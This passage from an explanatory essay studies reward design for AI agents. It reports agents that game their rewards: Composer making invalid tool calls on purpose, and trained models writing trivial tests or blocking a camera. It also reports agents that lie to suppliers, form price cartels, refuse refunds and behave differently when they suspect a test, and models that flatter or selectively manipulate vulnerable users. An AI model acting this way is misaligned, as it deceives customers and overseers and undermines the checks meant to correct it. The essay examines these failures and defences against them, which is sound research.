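The sum is over the 20 shoppers, and λ, the weight of the second task, was 1. A shopper's comments can show which part of a pitch was convincing, while the choice alone credits every sentence equally.

Each shopper chose between two pitches for the same product, which removed the influences other than the pitch that normally make a single purchase a poor training signal. This helps explain how the models could learn from only about a thousand products.

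To detect misconduct, El and Zou had the larger model GPT-4o compare each message with the original description, biography or article. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, a material the description did not mention. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. The researchers also counted populist rhetoric as misconduct, such as a candidate's attack on "the radical progressive left", though they acknowledge that populism can reflect real public feeling.

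The table gives the results for the two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with about 8 billion parameters. Each trained model competed with its untrained version for the audience's choices, and the gain is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's share exceeded 50%.

| Model and method | Sales gain | Misleading pitches | Vote gain | Election disinformation | Social media gain | Social media disinformation |
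|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +0.1 | 0.9% → 1.4% | +2.4 | 5.7% → 7.0% | +5.4 | 1.7% → 4.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +6.3 | 2.3% → 2.4% | +4.2 | 5.1% → 6.4% | +2.8 | 7.8% → 6.6% |
| Llama, text feedback | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The paper's best-known sales figures, a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, come from different training runs. Rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's sales by 6.3 points and deceptive marketing by 5.7%. Text feedback raised sales by 5.9 points and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. The headline election figures, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism, combine results from two models. The social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6%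 more disinformation, come from a single run.

### How much deception did the training cause?

The 14.0% rise is from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches among 1,024 products, a difference that chance could easily produce. The clearest increase is Qwen's on social media, where the number of posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49. But Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 15% to 29%. Overall, misconduct rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of misconduct, which is decent evidence of a general tendency but weak evidence of its size.

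The deception also can't explain most of the sales gain, unless GPT-4o missed most of the lies. With text feedback, the share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if every additional misleading pitch turned a loss into a win, they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points gained. Qwen's pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales. Training plausibly taught the models a confident, detailed style that shoppers liked, and some of the details were false. If so, a seller could remove misleading pitches from the training data and lose very few sales.

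That depends on a reliable detector. GPT-4o agreed with human judgments on 88 of 100 test examples. But half of those examples were positive, compared with only about 1% to 2% of the sales pitches. With so few real cases, even a small rate of false alarms could account for much of the total. El and Zou suggest using detectors during training but warn that no set of them can cover every kind of misconduct.

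The results also depended on the audience. The researchers repeated the experiment with shoppers described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The gains were mostly larger, but the average rise in misrepresentation fell from 29% to 18%. The average rise in social media disinformation fell from 71% to 9%, and election disinformation did not rise on average, but the average rise in populism went up from 10% to 19%.

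El and Zou then showed people pairs of product descriptions by Llama, one written before training with text feedback and one after. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated shoppers. The simulation therefore predicted people's first impressions well. But these people only said which description would make them more likely to buy. They didn't receive the products, so they couldn't check claims such as what a watch case was made of.

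Counting only sales that customers didn't later return would penalize some of these lies. El and Zou similarly suggest training on real users, who can draw on outside knowledge and penalize false claims. Their results support the concern about deception that succeeds before the reward arrives, but they don't test a broader outcome such as renewals.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to larger models. The trained models misled people despite explicit instructions to be truthful. A larger model might follow those instructions more reliably, but it might also be better at working out which lies would succeed.

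### Agents told to maximize profit

Profit is a much broader target than a shopper's first choice. The best-known tests of AI agents running a business for profit come from Andon Labs, an AI safety company. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and a vending machine in a simulated San Francisco. It spends a simulated year finding suppliers, negotiating by email, setting prices and restocking the machine. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and ends early if the model can't pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

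The second version is harder than the original because suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers may demand refunds. In a related test, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and each earns its own score.

In these tests, an already trained model is told that its primary goal is to maximize profits and its bank balance, and that the company will judge it solely on the final balance. The tests include no training on profit, so the results show how a model with its existing habits behaves when instructed to make money. An agent trained on profit might behave quite differently, because every run would reinforce whatever had raised the balance.

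The table shows five models' results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). The balances are averages over six solo runs, and the conduct occurred in both solo and arena games.

| Model | Final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
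| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place with $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It led GPT-6 Astra by about $970, slightly less than the $1,074 margin of error Andon Labs gives for Astra's score.

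Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged roughly the resulting amounts. In another, it asked its supplier for a discount and was refused, then told a competing supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices, which the competitor matched.

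If profit had been the reward, training would probably have reinforced that second lie, because it lowered the agent's costs without otherwise hurting its bank balance. The same may be true of refusing refunds. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, season, weather and price as the main causes of sales. If the machine's reputation has no effect, an agent loses nothing by refusing every refund, whereas the shop that sells kitchen goods would eventually lose members.

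The most profitable model in the September table never lied, so a high profit in this simulation does not require dishonesty. But comparing models can't show whether lying raises profit, because models also differ in skill. Even the most profitable model might have earned more by lying. To find out, researchers would need to run one model many times, with and without lying.

### Why some of the models behaved well

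*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. When it turned down a price-fixing deal, it reasoned that colluding was "risky and probably against the rules". At times it considered what penalties the simulation might include. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had explained its refusals in terms of ethics and integrity. A model that avoids collusion because it expects punishment may start to collude once it realizes that nobody will punish it.

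The next model in the series, Claude Fable 5, behaved worse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Those prices affected Fable 5's own profit, so this is a clear example of an agent acting on a control incentive. In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

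Some models also recognize the test. Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details from the paper on the benchmark, including that every product has a fixed sensitivity to price. 新智元 reports that the model took a supplier's closure for a trap and suspected that customer complaints were test questions. It placed only orders too small for wholesale prices, and it paid 40% more for the same goods. It finished twelfth, with $9,628. Andon Labs attributes only part of the low score to this caution. Still, how a model behaves when it believes it is being tested may be a poor guide to how it would run a real shop.

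In the nearest real-world counterpart, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions also told it to generate profits. According to Anthropic, it came close to succeeding but failed in curious ways. That model is much weaker than the ones in the table, so the trial is weak evidence of how a current agent would treat real suppliers.

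Training on a simulated year of profit would avoid the problem of outside causes, but it would be expensive. At public prices, a simulated year in Vending-Bench costs about $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Even at the lower price, running 259,200 of these years, the number of episodes in the AppWorld study, would cost about $27 million. A developer pays less than the public price to run its own model, but would still have a strong reason to look for shorter tasks.

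### Training on live users

Real users provide a training signal without a simulator. Cursor first tried this with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion that the programmer can accept or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and making no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

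0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to others.

Tab receives over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor could release a new version and collect its data within two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate (in relative terms). The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), assuming there were as many opportunities to make suggestions as before. On these figures, the main benefit was fewer interruptions, which the reward for staying silent was meant to achieve.

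By March 2026, Cursor was applying a similar method to Composer, its agent for larger programming tasks. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments, where it is fairly easy to reproduce a computer but hard to reproduce the person giving the instructions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

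1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model.
2. It turns the users' responses into rewards and updates the model.
3. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to catch any significant decline.
4. It releases the new version to users if the results are good.

Because the cycle is short, nearly all the training data comes from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues expect that training on data from earlier versions would make over-optimization more likely. Even with fresh data, they found the signal noisy and needed large batches to make progress.

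An experiment compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live traffic. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The training probably rewarded something close to the first two measures. Those two results show that the method can improve such measures with real users, but they are weaker evidence that the users' software got better.

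The sample-size rule helps explain why the batches had to be large. If 80% of edits used to persist and the 2.28% is a relative increase, the rate rose to 81.8%, and detecting that change takes about 7,500 edits from each version. If the gain built up evenly over 50 updates, each update would have contributed a fiftieth of it, and detecting one update's effect would take 2,500 times as many edits, or about 19 million. Training can work with fewer, but the calculation suggests that one cycle provides little evidence of whether the latest change helped.

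### Do real users expose cheating?

Composer learned at least two ways to avoid negative rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so those examples could never earn a negative reward. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task.

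This can happen even though a discarded example produces no update. On a hard task, most ordinary attempts earn negative rewards and become less likely. The broken call is never penalized, so it becomes more likely, because the probabilities must sum to 1. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. The AppWorld researchers had a similar safeguard from the start, since they discarded only the failures they could attribute to their own infrastructure.

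The second exploit was to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so asking let it avoid a penalty. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the reward never penalized asking too many questions. The rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Fin's billing rule, if used as a reward, would encourage guessing instead of asking.

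Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users gives a model more to exploit but makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will react when it doesn't work, so each attempt to cheat acts like a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition.

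The two exploits only partly support this. A programmer whose task ended in a broken tool call had good reason to be annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those examples. Jackson and colleagues report that monitoring caught the fall in editing. A company can learn of a failure from users' reactions only if it records them and somebody checks for the pattern. Users also can't react to a fault they haven't noticed. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, but a security hole in its code might go unnoticed for months.

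Cursor expects its agents to work for longer on their own, with users checking on them every few hours or less often. Users would then give feedback less frequently, but they would be judging a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. This would move training toward a broader outcome, and Cursor would have to find enough data for it.

### When users like the wrong thing

Users don't reliably catch a model's cheating when it cheats by pleasing them. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

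OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because several things changed at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

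OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. The users' ratings made the problem harder to see, because a user who enjoys a flattering answer gives it a thumbs-up, and any harm comes later, outside the conversation.

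A few months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had produced a more extreme version of this in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they trained small models on feedback from simulated users in several roles, including a therapist and a booking assistant. Some models learned to encourage users' harmful habits. A booking assistant learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, because users gave feedback before finding out.

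The study's most worrying result came from a mixed population in which only 2% of users responded well to manipulation. The model learned to recognize those users from what they wrote and manipulate them, while behaving normally with almost everyone else. A reviewer reading 100 random conversations would expect only two to involve vulnerable users, so the average conversation would look fine. Adding safety training and filtering the training data with another language model helped in some cases, but in others these measures backfired and led to subtler manipulation.

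The study used small models and scripted situations, and its simulated users were designed to reward manipulation, so it doesn't measure how many real users would reward it. But it shows that a model can learn to manipulate from ratings alone, and can learn to manipulate only the people on whom it works.

### Rewarding forecasts of events

A trainer can also use broad, noisy events without giving the agent a reason to influence them, by rewarding it for *predicting* them. Suppose an agent gives an event the probability p, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A common reward is the negative of the Brier score:

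reward = −(p − y)²

If the event's true probability is q, the average reward is

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The second term depends only on the event, so the agent can improve its average reward only by bringing p closer to q. An honest forecast is therefore the best one. The agent has almost no control over an election result, but its score for forecasting one depends only on the forecast and the result.

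Because the forecast doesn't change the event, the trainer can also calculate exactly what any other forecast would have scored.

Luck still affects the scores. Suppose each event in a set has a 70% chance of happening, and one version of the agent forecasts 70% while another forecasts 60%. The first version scores only 0.01 better on average, and the second scores better on the 30% of events that don't happen. To detect the difference with the usual confidence, the trainer needs about 3,300 events for each version if they forecast different events, or about 660 if both forecast the same events.

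In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a model this way on relevant news headlines and questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Their 14-billion-parameter model matched or surpassed the accuracy of OpenAI's much larger o1, and its stated probabilities were considerably closer to how often the events happened. In simulated trading on Polymarket, its bets returned over 10%.

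A trainer can avoid a long wait by using events that have already happened, as long as the model can't find out the answer. If a headline leaked it, the model could score well without learning to forecast. The method also teaches the agent only to predict, so a shop owner could get a good forecast of which customers will cancel and still not know how to keep them.

The owner should also keep such a forecaster away from the customers. If a customer has a 50% chance of renewing, the best possible forecast scores −0.25 on average. But if the forecaster also answers that customer's messages, it can make her cancel by being rude, predict the cancellation with certainty and score 0.

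## Can judging each step in advance replace rewarding results?

A trainer can reward an agent according to someone else's forecast of how useful its actions will be, rather than for the agent's own forecasts. In the shop, a supervisor would read each draft reply and score how much she expects it to help. The agent would receive that score as its reward, whatever the customer did next. Researchers call such a score *approval*.

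Approval can reflect a broad aim, such as keeping the customer for years, but the supervisor gives it before the reply goes out, so later events such as a courier strike can't add noise to it. Suppose she scores replies out of ten, the better of two replies gets half a point more on average, and her scores have a standard deviation of one point. By the sample-size rule, about 63 scored replies of each kind are enough to detect the difference, compared with 627,000 episodes of each kind for renewals. But the agent learns only what the supervisor believes, so errors in her judgement distort its training. If she wrongly thinks that long apologies keep customers, more data will just teach the agent to apologize at length.

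In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*, which take whichever action their overseer would rate highest after thinking it over. Christiano expected errors to do less damage this way. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake, while an agent with a careless overseer mostly does careless work, which the overseer can notice and correct.

*The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, a research organization that built AI tools for reasoning, makes a similar case for supervising an AI system's process instead of its outcomes. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, without having watched similar telescopes succeed. An AI business adviser could likewise learn from decisions that look good to a well-equipped supervisor beforehand, rather than from decisions that turned out to be profitable.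 The method would work even where results take decades, and the adviser would have no outcome measure to game. Ought also expected strong pressure against the method, because developers can almost always improve a system's score on any one metric by training the whole system on it.

### How MONA works

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method and tested it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favors actions at step t that lead to a high return:

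rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA keeps only the first term and adds the overseer's approval of that step:

rₜ + approvalₜ

Nothing after step t changes this sum, so any foresight has to come from the overseer. The trainer collects a whole episode as usual, cuts it into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward and runs an ordinary policy-gradient update.

Many trainers already score individual steps, but they usually let later scores count toward earlier steps. Suppose the support agent first summarizes a complaint and later proposes a solution, and the supervisor who scores the solution reads only the summary. The customer needs a new kettle by Saturday. If the summary leaves that out, the agent can propose a Monday delivery, which is easier to arrange, and still get a high score. Ordinary training reinforces the omission because a high score followed it. Under MONA, the agent's reward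 for the summary is only the supervisor's score for it, so the later score doesn't reward leaving out the deadline, even if the supervisor never notices.

The omission and the late delivery together form a *multi-step reward hack*, in which the agent gets the high reward only by taking at least two steps. In a *single-step reward hack*, one bad action scores well by itself, as when the supervisor likes a flattering reply. MONA removes the incentive to set up multi-step hacks but not the incentive for single-step hacks.

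Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove that MONA limits what an agent has an incentive to control. In ordinary training, paths run from each action through every later situation to every later reward, so the agent has a control incentive over all of them. Under MONA, the only paths from an action lead through the immediate situation to that step's own reward and approval, so the agent has a control incentive over those three things and nothing later.

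The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. The theorem describes what training rewards, which may differ from the agent's goals. A model might have acquired long-term goals before this training began, or might even acquire them from the approval, since Carlsmith's warning about rewards based on forecasts applies here too.

### The experiments

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, which a fixed copy of the model scored for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote the code and was rewarded with the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a penalty for length. The code's score counted ten times as much as the tests' score. The model was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the prompt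 told it to write incorrect solutions.

The researchers trained the model on 649 problems, with ten runs of each method. Both methods used the same scores, but only ordinary training counted the code's score as part of the reward for writing the tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was typically writing one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers kept out of training.

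This is good evidence that passing rewards backward caused the hack, because nothing else differed. It is weaker evidence that MONA teaches good behavior. The MONA agent's tests were more varied, but their score did not reward variety, so the model probably had this habit already and ordinary training weakened it.

In a second two-step task, about loan applications, ordinary training also produced a hidden strategy that MONA avoided.

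The third experiment allowed episodes of up to 50 steps. On a 4-by-4 grid, an agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per move. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could get around this by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. The approval was based on the exact value of each position to a player who behaves as the designers intended.

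In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) took the figures for the first two rows of this table from DeepMind's released data. The third row comes from Heath's own extension, in which trained classifiers gave the approval.

| Training | Hacked the camera | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

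Farquhar and colleagues also used MONA to train an agent that always hacked, and the agent unlearned the hack. But exact approval makes the task easy, since the overseer knows the value of every move. Heath replaced exact approval with one classifier that predicted intended behavior and another that predicted hacking, and rewarded the agent for the difference. The best agent never hacked, but it mostly failed at the task, and an agent that rarely finishes anything has few chances to hack. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. The second classifier also had to learn what hacking looks like, and a trainer who can't recognize hacking couldn't teach it that. This follow-up therefore leaves open whether an imperfect overseer can make MONA both safe and useful.

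The original paper is somewhat encouraging on that point. A trainer can credit each action with the rewards from the next few steps, called the horizon, and use approval to account for later effects. In the grid, longer horizons made the agent better at the task but also more likely to find the hack. Even with very noisy approval, some horizon gave good results without hacking. The safe horizon was longer when blocking the camera took more boxes. In a real task, though, the trainer does not know how many steps a hack would take.

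### When results leak back into approval

An overseer will want to improve her forecasts by seeing what each step leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tested one way to do this. They had a separate model, which training did not change, finish the task from the agent's first step, and they used the result as the approval for that step. The agent learned to write its first step so that the other model would complete the hack.

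The table applies the paper's list of ways to construct approval to the shop, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the supervisor scores a reply | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help her finish the job herself | The agent can't learn plans that she couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | A reply can seem more useful than it is |
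| Asks a prediction market or a research team | Forecasters may foresee a successful hack and score it highly |
| Finishes the conversation herself in a simulator | The agent can nudge her into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| Waits for the real result | Training is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second row to often be the right choice. If a trainer estimates step scores by having the agent finish the task many times, those scores belong in the fifth row, and most of the protection is lost even though the agent is scored at every step.

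The supervisor can still take earlier results into account. When she scores the third reply, she can read the customer's answer to the second, but she can't change the second reply's reward. In a discussion of Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post on the method, Rohin Shah gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive supervisor might mistakenly approve a click on "Menu", but she would then approve going back and clicking "Book". The agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. Shah would also let the supervisor see the immediate effect of a click before scoring it, because that seems safe and prevents many simple errors.

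### What approval costs

Someone has to judge every step, and the AppWorld training run contained as many as 13 million. At one minute per step, a person would need more than 100 working years to score them. Larger steps would mean fewer judgements, but Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step small enough that it can be evaluated accurately and can't do unacceptable harm.

In practice, an AI model would have to do most of the scoring. Developers are already building models for related work. *The Horizon Gap* describes Think-RM, which trains the judging model itself to reason over long horizons, and SWE-TRACE, which scores software agents' steps partly against written rubrics. But a more capable judge may not be enough. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) tested and rejected the hypothesis that improving the judge makes supervision sufficient on open-ended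 goals. Its results suggest that the limit can be the information the judge receives, as in the kettle example, where even a brilliant supervisor who reads only the summary can't know about Saturday.

The forecasts can be quite inaccurate and still train the agent to choose the best action. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the condition under which maximizing step rewards also maximizes the final outcome: in each situation, every action with the highest total step reward must also be one of the best for the outcome. Under MONA, that total is just the current step's reward. So if the supervisor expects one reply to give a 95% chance of renewal and another 60%, when the true figures are 81% and 80%, the agent still learns to send the better reply. If she scores them equally, it may settle on the worse one. And when the agent can raise the recorded outcome by lying, the trainer wants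 her ranking of the replies to differ from a ranking by recorded outcome.

Approval can even produce an agent that outperforms its overseer. Suppose the overseer's approval of each step equals the reward she would expect to earn if she took over after it. An agent that always chooses the step with the highest sum of reward and approval does at least as well as she would alone, because each choice is at least as good as hers would have been, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

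MONA gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognize. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that top players at first took for a blunder, and an overseer would have scored it badly. Silver and Sutton make the same objection to rewards based on experts' opinions. The objection is strongest where the recorded result can be trusted, as in Go. When the measure is faulty, a strategy that nobody understands may score well only because it exploits the fault.

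Richard Ngo has argued that this drawback is too serious. In ordinary training, a trainer who can't tell whether an email was a good idea can wait to see the results before rewarding the agent, but with approval the trainer has to decide before the email goes out. Ngo also doubts the safety benefit, because an overseer who can predict results well enough to train a competitive agent will end up rewarding much the same plans, including manipulative ones. Shah replied that small errors in a reward can make a catastrophic plan score well, while small errors in approval rarely do, since the overseer would have to approve the plan's individual steps. This seems right when the steps look alarming, but less convincing when they all look ordinary. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that each step toward a harmful result might seem best to people.

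MONA's creators did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they considered the risks from those systems limited. They advised developers to improve monitoring first. Their example of a future problem is an agent that is rewarded for profit and discovers that it can extort people by email. A scanner might catch the agent's malicious code, but if the scanner's verdict is part of the reward, ordinary training can teach the agent to disguise the code. Under MONA, disguising the code would bring no extra reward unless the overseer thought the disguise was useful.

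The case for waiting has weakened since then, because agents now often cheat. But one of Rogero's main examples, hard-coding the answers to tests, can take a single step, and MONA would not prevent it. In DeepMind's programming experiment, the agent sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test, and the penalty for length, rather than MONA, removed the incentive to do this. OpenAI models exploited an internal system for more than two months, which is closer to the behavior MONA addresses, though nobody has shown that MONA would have stopped them.

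### Can people recognize a good next step?

Carlsmith gives a hopeful example in which you want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but have no idea how. You ask an AI for a plan, and then for next steps as circumstances change. The AI cares only about the reward you give for each suggestion, and it is not powerful enough to seize control of that reward. If you can recognize good next steps, even ones you couldn't have thought of, the AI's best strategy is to suggest steps that actually lead to the money. It can therefore help with a long project without having a long-term goal of its own.

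The example assumes that judging a step is easier than coming up with it. This is often true of mathematical proofs and bug reports, and Carlsmith thinks much AI safety research consists of short tasks that people could check. But many long projects are hard because people can't tell which next step is good. Even people who evaluate business plans for a living back many companies that fail. Carlsmith lists this objection himself, along with three others: developers may be unable to give an AI only short-term goals, someone could easily turn such an AI into a dangerous long-term planner, and competitors may get better results by training directly on long-term outcomes.

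Small errors of judgement also accumulate. If a project takes 100 steps and the supervisor recognizes the right action at each step 95% of the time, she gets all 100 right only 0.6% of the time. The project can still succeed if she can soon see and reverse her mistakes, as with the wrong click on the restaurant's website. A ten-year lease on a bad location is harder to reverse. Approval therefore works better for long projects whose errors are frequent but visible and correctable than for projects that depend on a few irreversible decisions.

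When her judgement does fail, the failure may be fairly mild, though it could still bankrupt a shop. Carlsmith points out that if the AI can persuade people to reward plans that won't work, the result is attractive plans that fail, rather than plans for seizing power.

Ought describes a compromise for its business adviser. The supervisor decides which actions look good in advance, and a model that predicts long-term results chooses only among those that look about equally good. In the shop, such a model could learn from past renewals that customers stay longer after a prompt replacement than after a voucher. It might also learn that they stay longer when they believe canceling takes six weeks, but the agent could not act on that if the supervisor recognized the lie and rejected the reply.

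## How can a quick narrow measure and a slow broad one be used together?

Companies that run websites and apps constantly face the shop owner's problem, and they have worked out some of the statistics. In an *A/B test*, a company shows a change to one random group of users but not another, then compares the two groups. It would like to judge the change by its *north star metric*, the slow measure it treats as success, such as how many subscribers stay. But most changes move the north star too little to detect, so companies often decide by a *proxy metric*, a quicker and more sensitive stand-in such as clicks.

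### What makes a good proxy

A proxy has to respond to changes and move in the same direction as the north star. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) measured both properties in more than 300 past experiments on a Google recommendation system. It defined *sensitivity* as the share of experiments in which a metric moved by a statistically significant amount, and *directional agreement* as the correlation, across experiments, between the metric's early change and the north star's later change. Among 70 metrics, the more sensitive ones tended to agree less with the north star. The north star's own early reading had the highest directional agreement and the lowest sensitivity.

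The researchers then searched for weighted averages of several metrics that were *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other weights would improve one property without worsening the other. Their north star metric was the number of daily users in the last week of a 30-day experiment. In more than 500 later experiments, the chosen proxy moved significantly 8.5 times as often as the north star's early reading. When the north star eventually moved, the proxy had detected the change 72% of the time and the early reading about 40%. The proxy never moved in the opposite direction from the north star in these experiments, and did so less than 1% of the time in other analyses. These results are strong, but a month is much shorter than the year a shop membership lasts.

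Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, put sensitivity and agreement into one number. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its *observed* effect and the north star's *true* effect, which works out to

quality = ρ / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true proxy effects)

where ρ is the correlation between the two metrics' true effects. The noise variance shrinks as the experiment grows, so the best proxy depends on the number of users.

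Suppose the shop can use "no new message within a week", with ρ = 0.5, or "orders over the next month", with ρ = 0.8 but much more noise. In a small experiment, the noise variance is a quarter of the true variance for messages and eight times the true variance for orders. The qualities are then 0.45 and 0.27, so messages are the better measure. With 100 times as many customers, the qualities become 0.50 and 0.77, so orders are the better measure.

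Estimating ρ requires care because the noise in the two metrics is often correlated too. A group that happens to contain keen customers will order more and renew more, whatever the agent wrote. In a synthetic example from the same paper, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, but noise with twice the variance and a correlation of 0.7 raises the observed correlation to 0.53. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore estimate the noise within each experiment and remove its contribution. On 307 real A/B tests, their method reached a quality of 0.302 on held-out tests, compared with 0.279 for an earlier method that used the same weights for experiments of every size.

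### The blending rule

That method assumes that a new experiment won't have a result for the north star. Often the company has the result, but it is too noisy to trust alone. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) derives how much weight each metric should get in that case and applies the answer at Netflix.

Each experiment has a true effect P on the proxy and Y on the north star. With n users in each group, the company sees noisy estimates of both. It computes a blended score, a times the proxy estimate plus (1 − a) times the north star estimate, and launches the change if the score is significantly above zero. The best a is the one that gives the largest average gain in Y from launched changes. Three quantities determine it:

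- Σ is a matrix of the true effects across experiments. Its diagonal holds how much the effects on each metric vary from one experiment to the next, and the off-diagonal entry holds how far the two move together.
- Ω is a matrix of the differences between individual users, which are the source of the noise. Comparing two groups of n users gives a noise matrix of N = 2Ω/n.
- c is the north star's column of Σ. It holds the covariance of each metric's true effect with Y, so it measures how good a guide each metric would be without noise.

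Write the weights as w = (a, 1 − a). The variance of the score across experiments is V = wᵀ(Σ + N)w, and the part due to noise is wᵀNw. The derivation has four steps:

1. If effects and noise follow normal distributions, an experiment whose score is u standard deviations above zero has an average true north star effect of u(w·c)/√V.
2. The company launches when the score exceeds z standard errors, which means when u is above t = z√(wᵀNw / V).
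3. Averaging over all experiments, and counting zero for those it doesn't launch, gives a return of (w·c)/√V × φ(t), where φ(t) is the height of the normal curve at t.
4. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero, and dropping a term that is negligible in large experiments, gives the rule:

w ∝ (Σ + (1 + z²) · 2Ω/n)⁻¹ c

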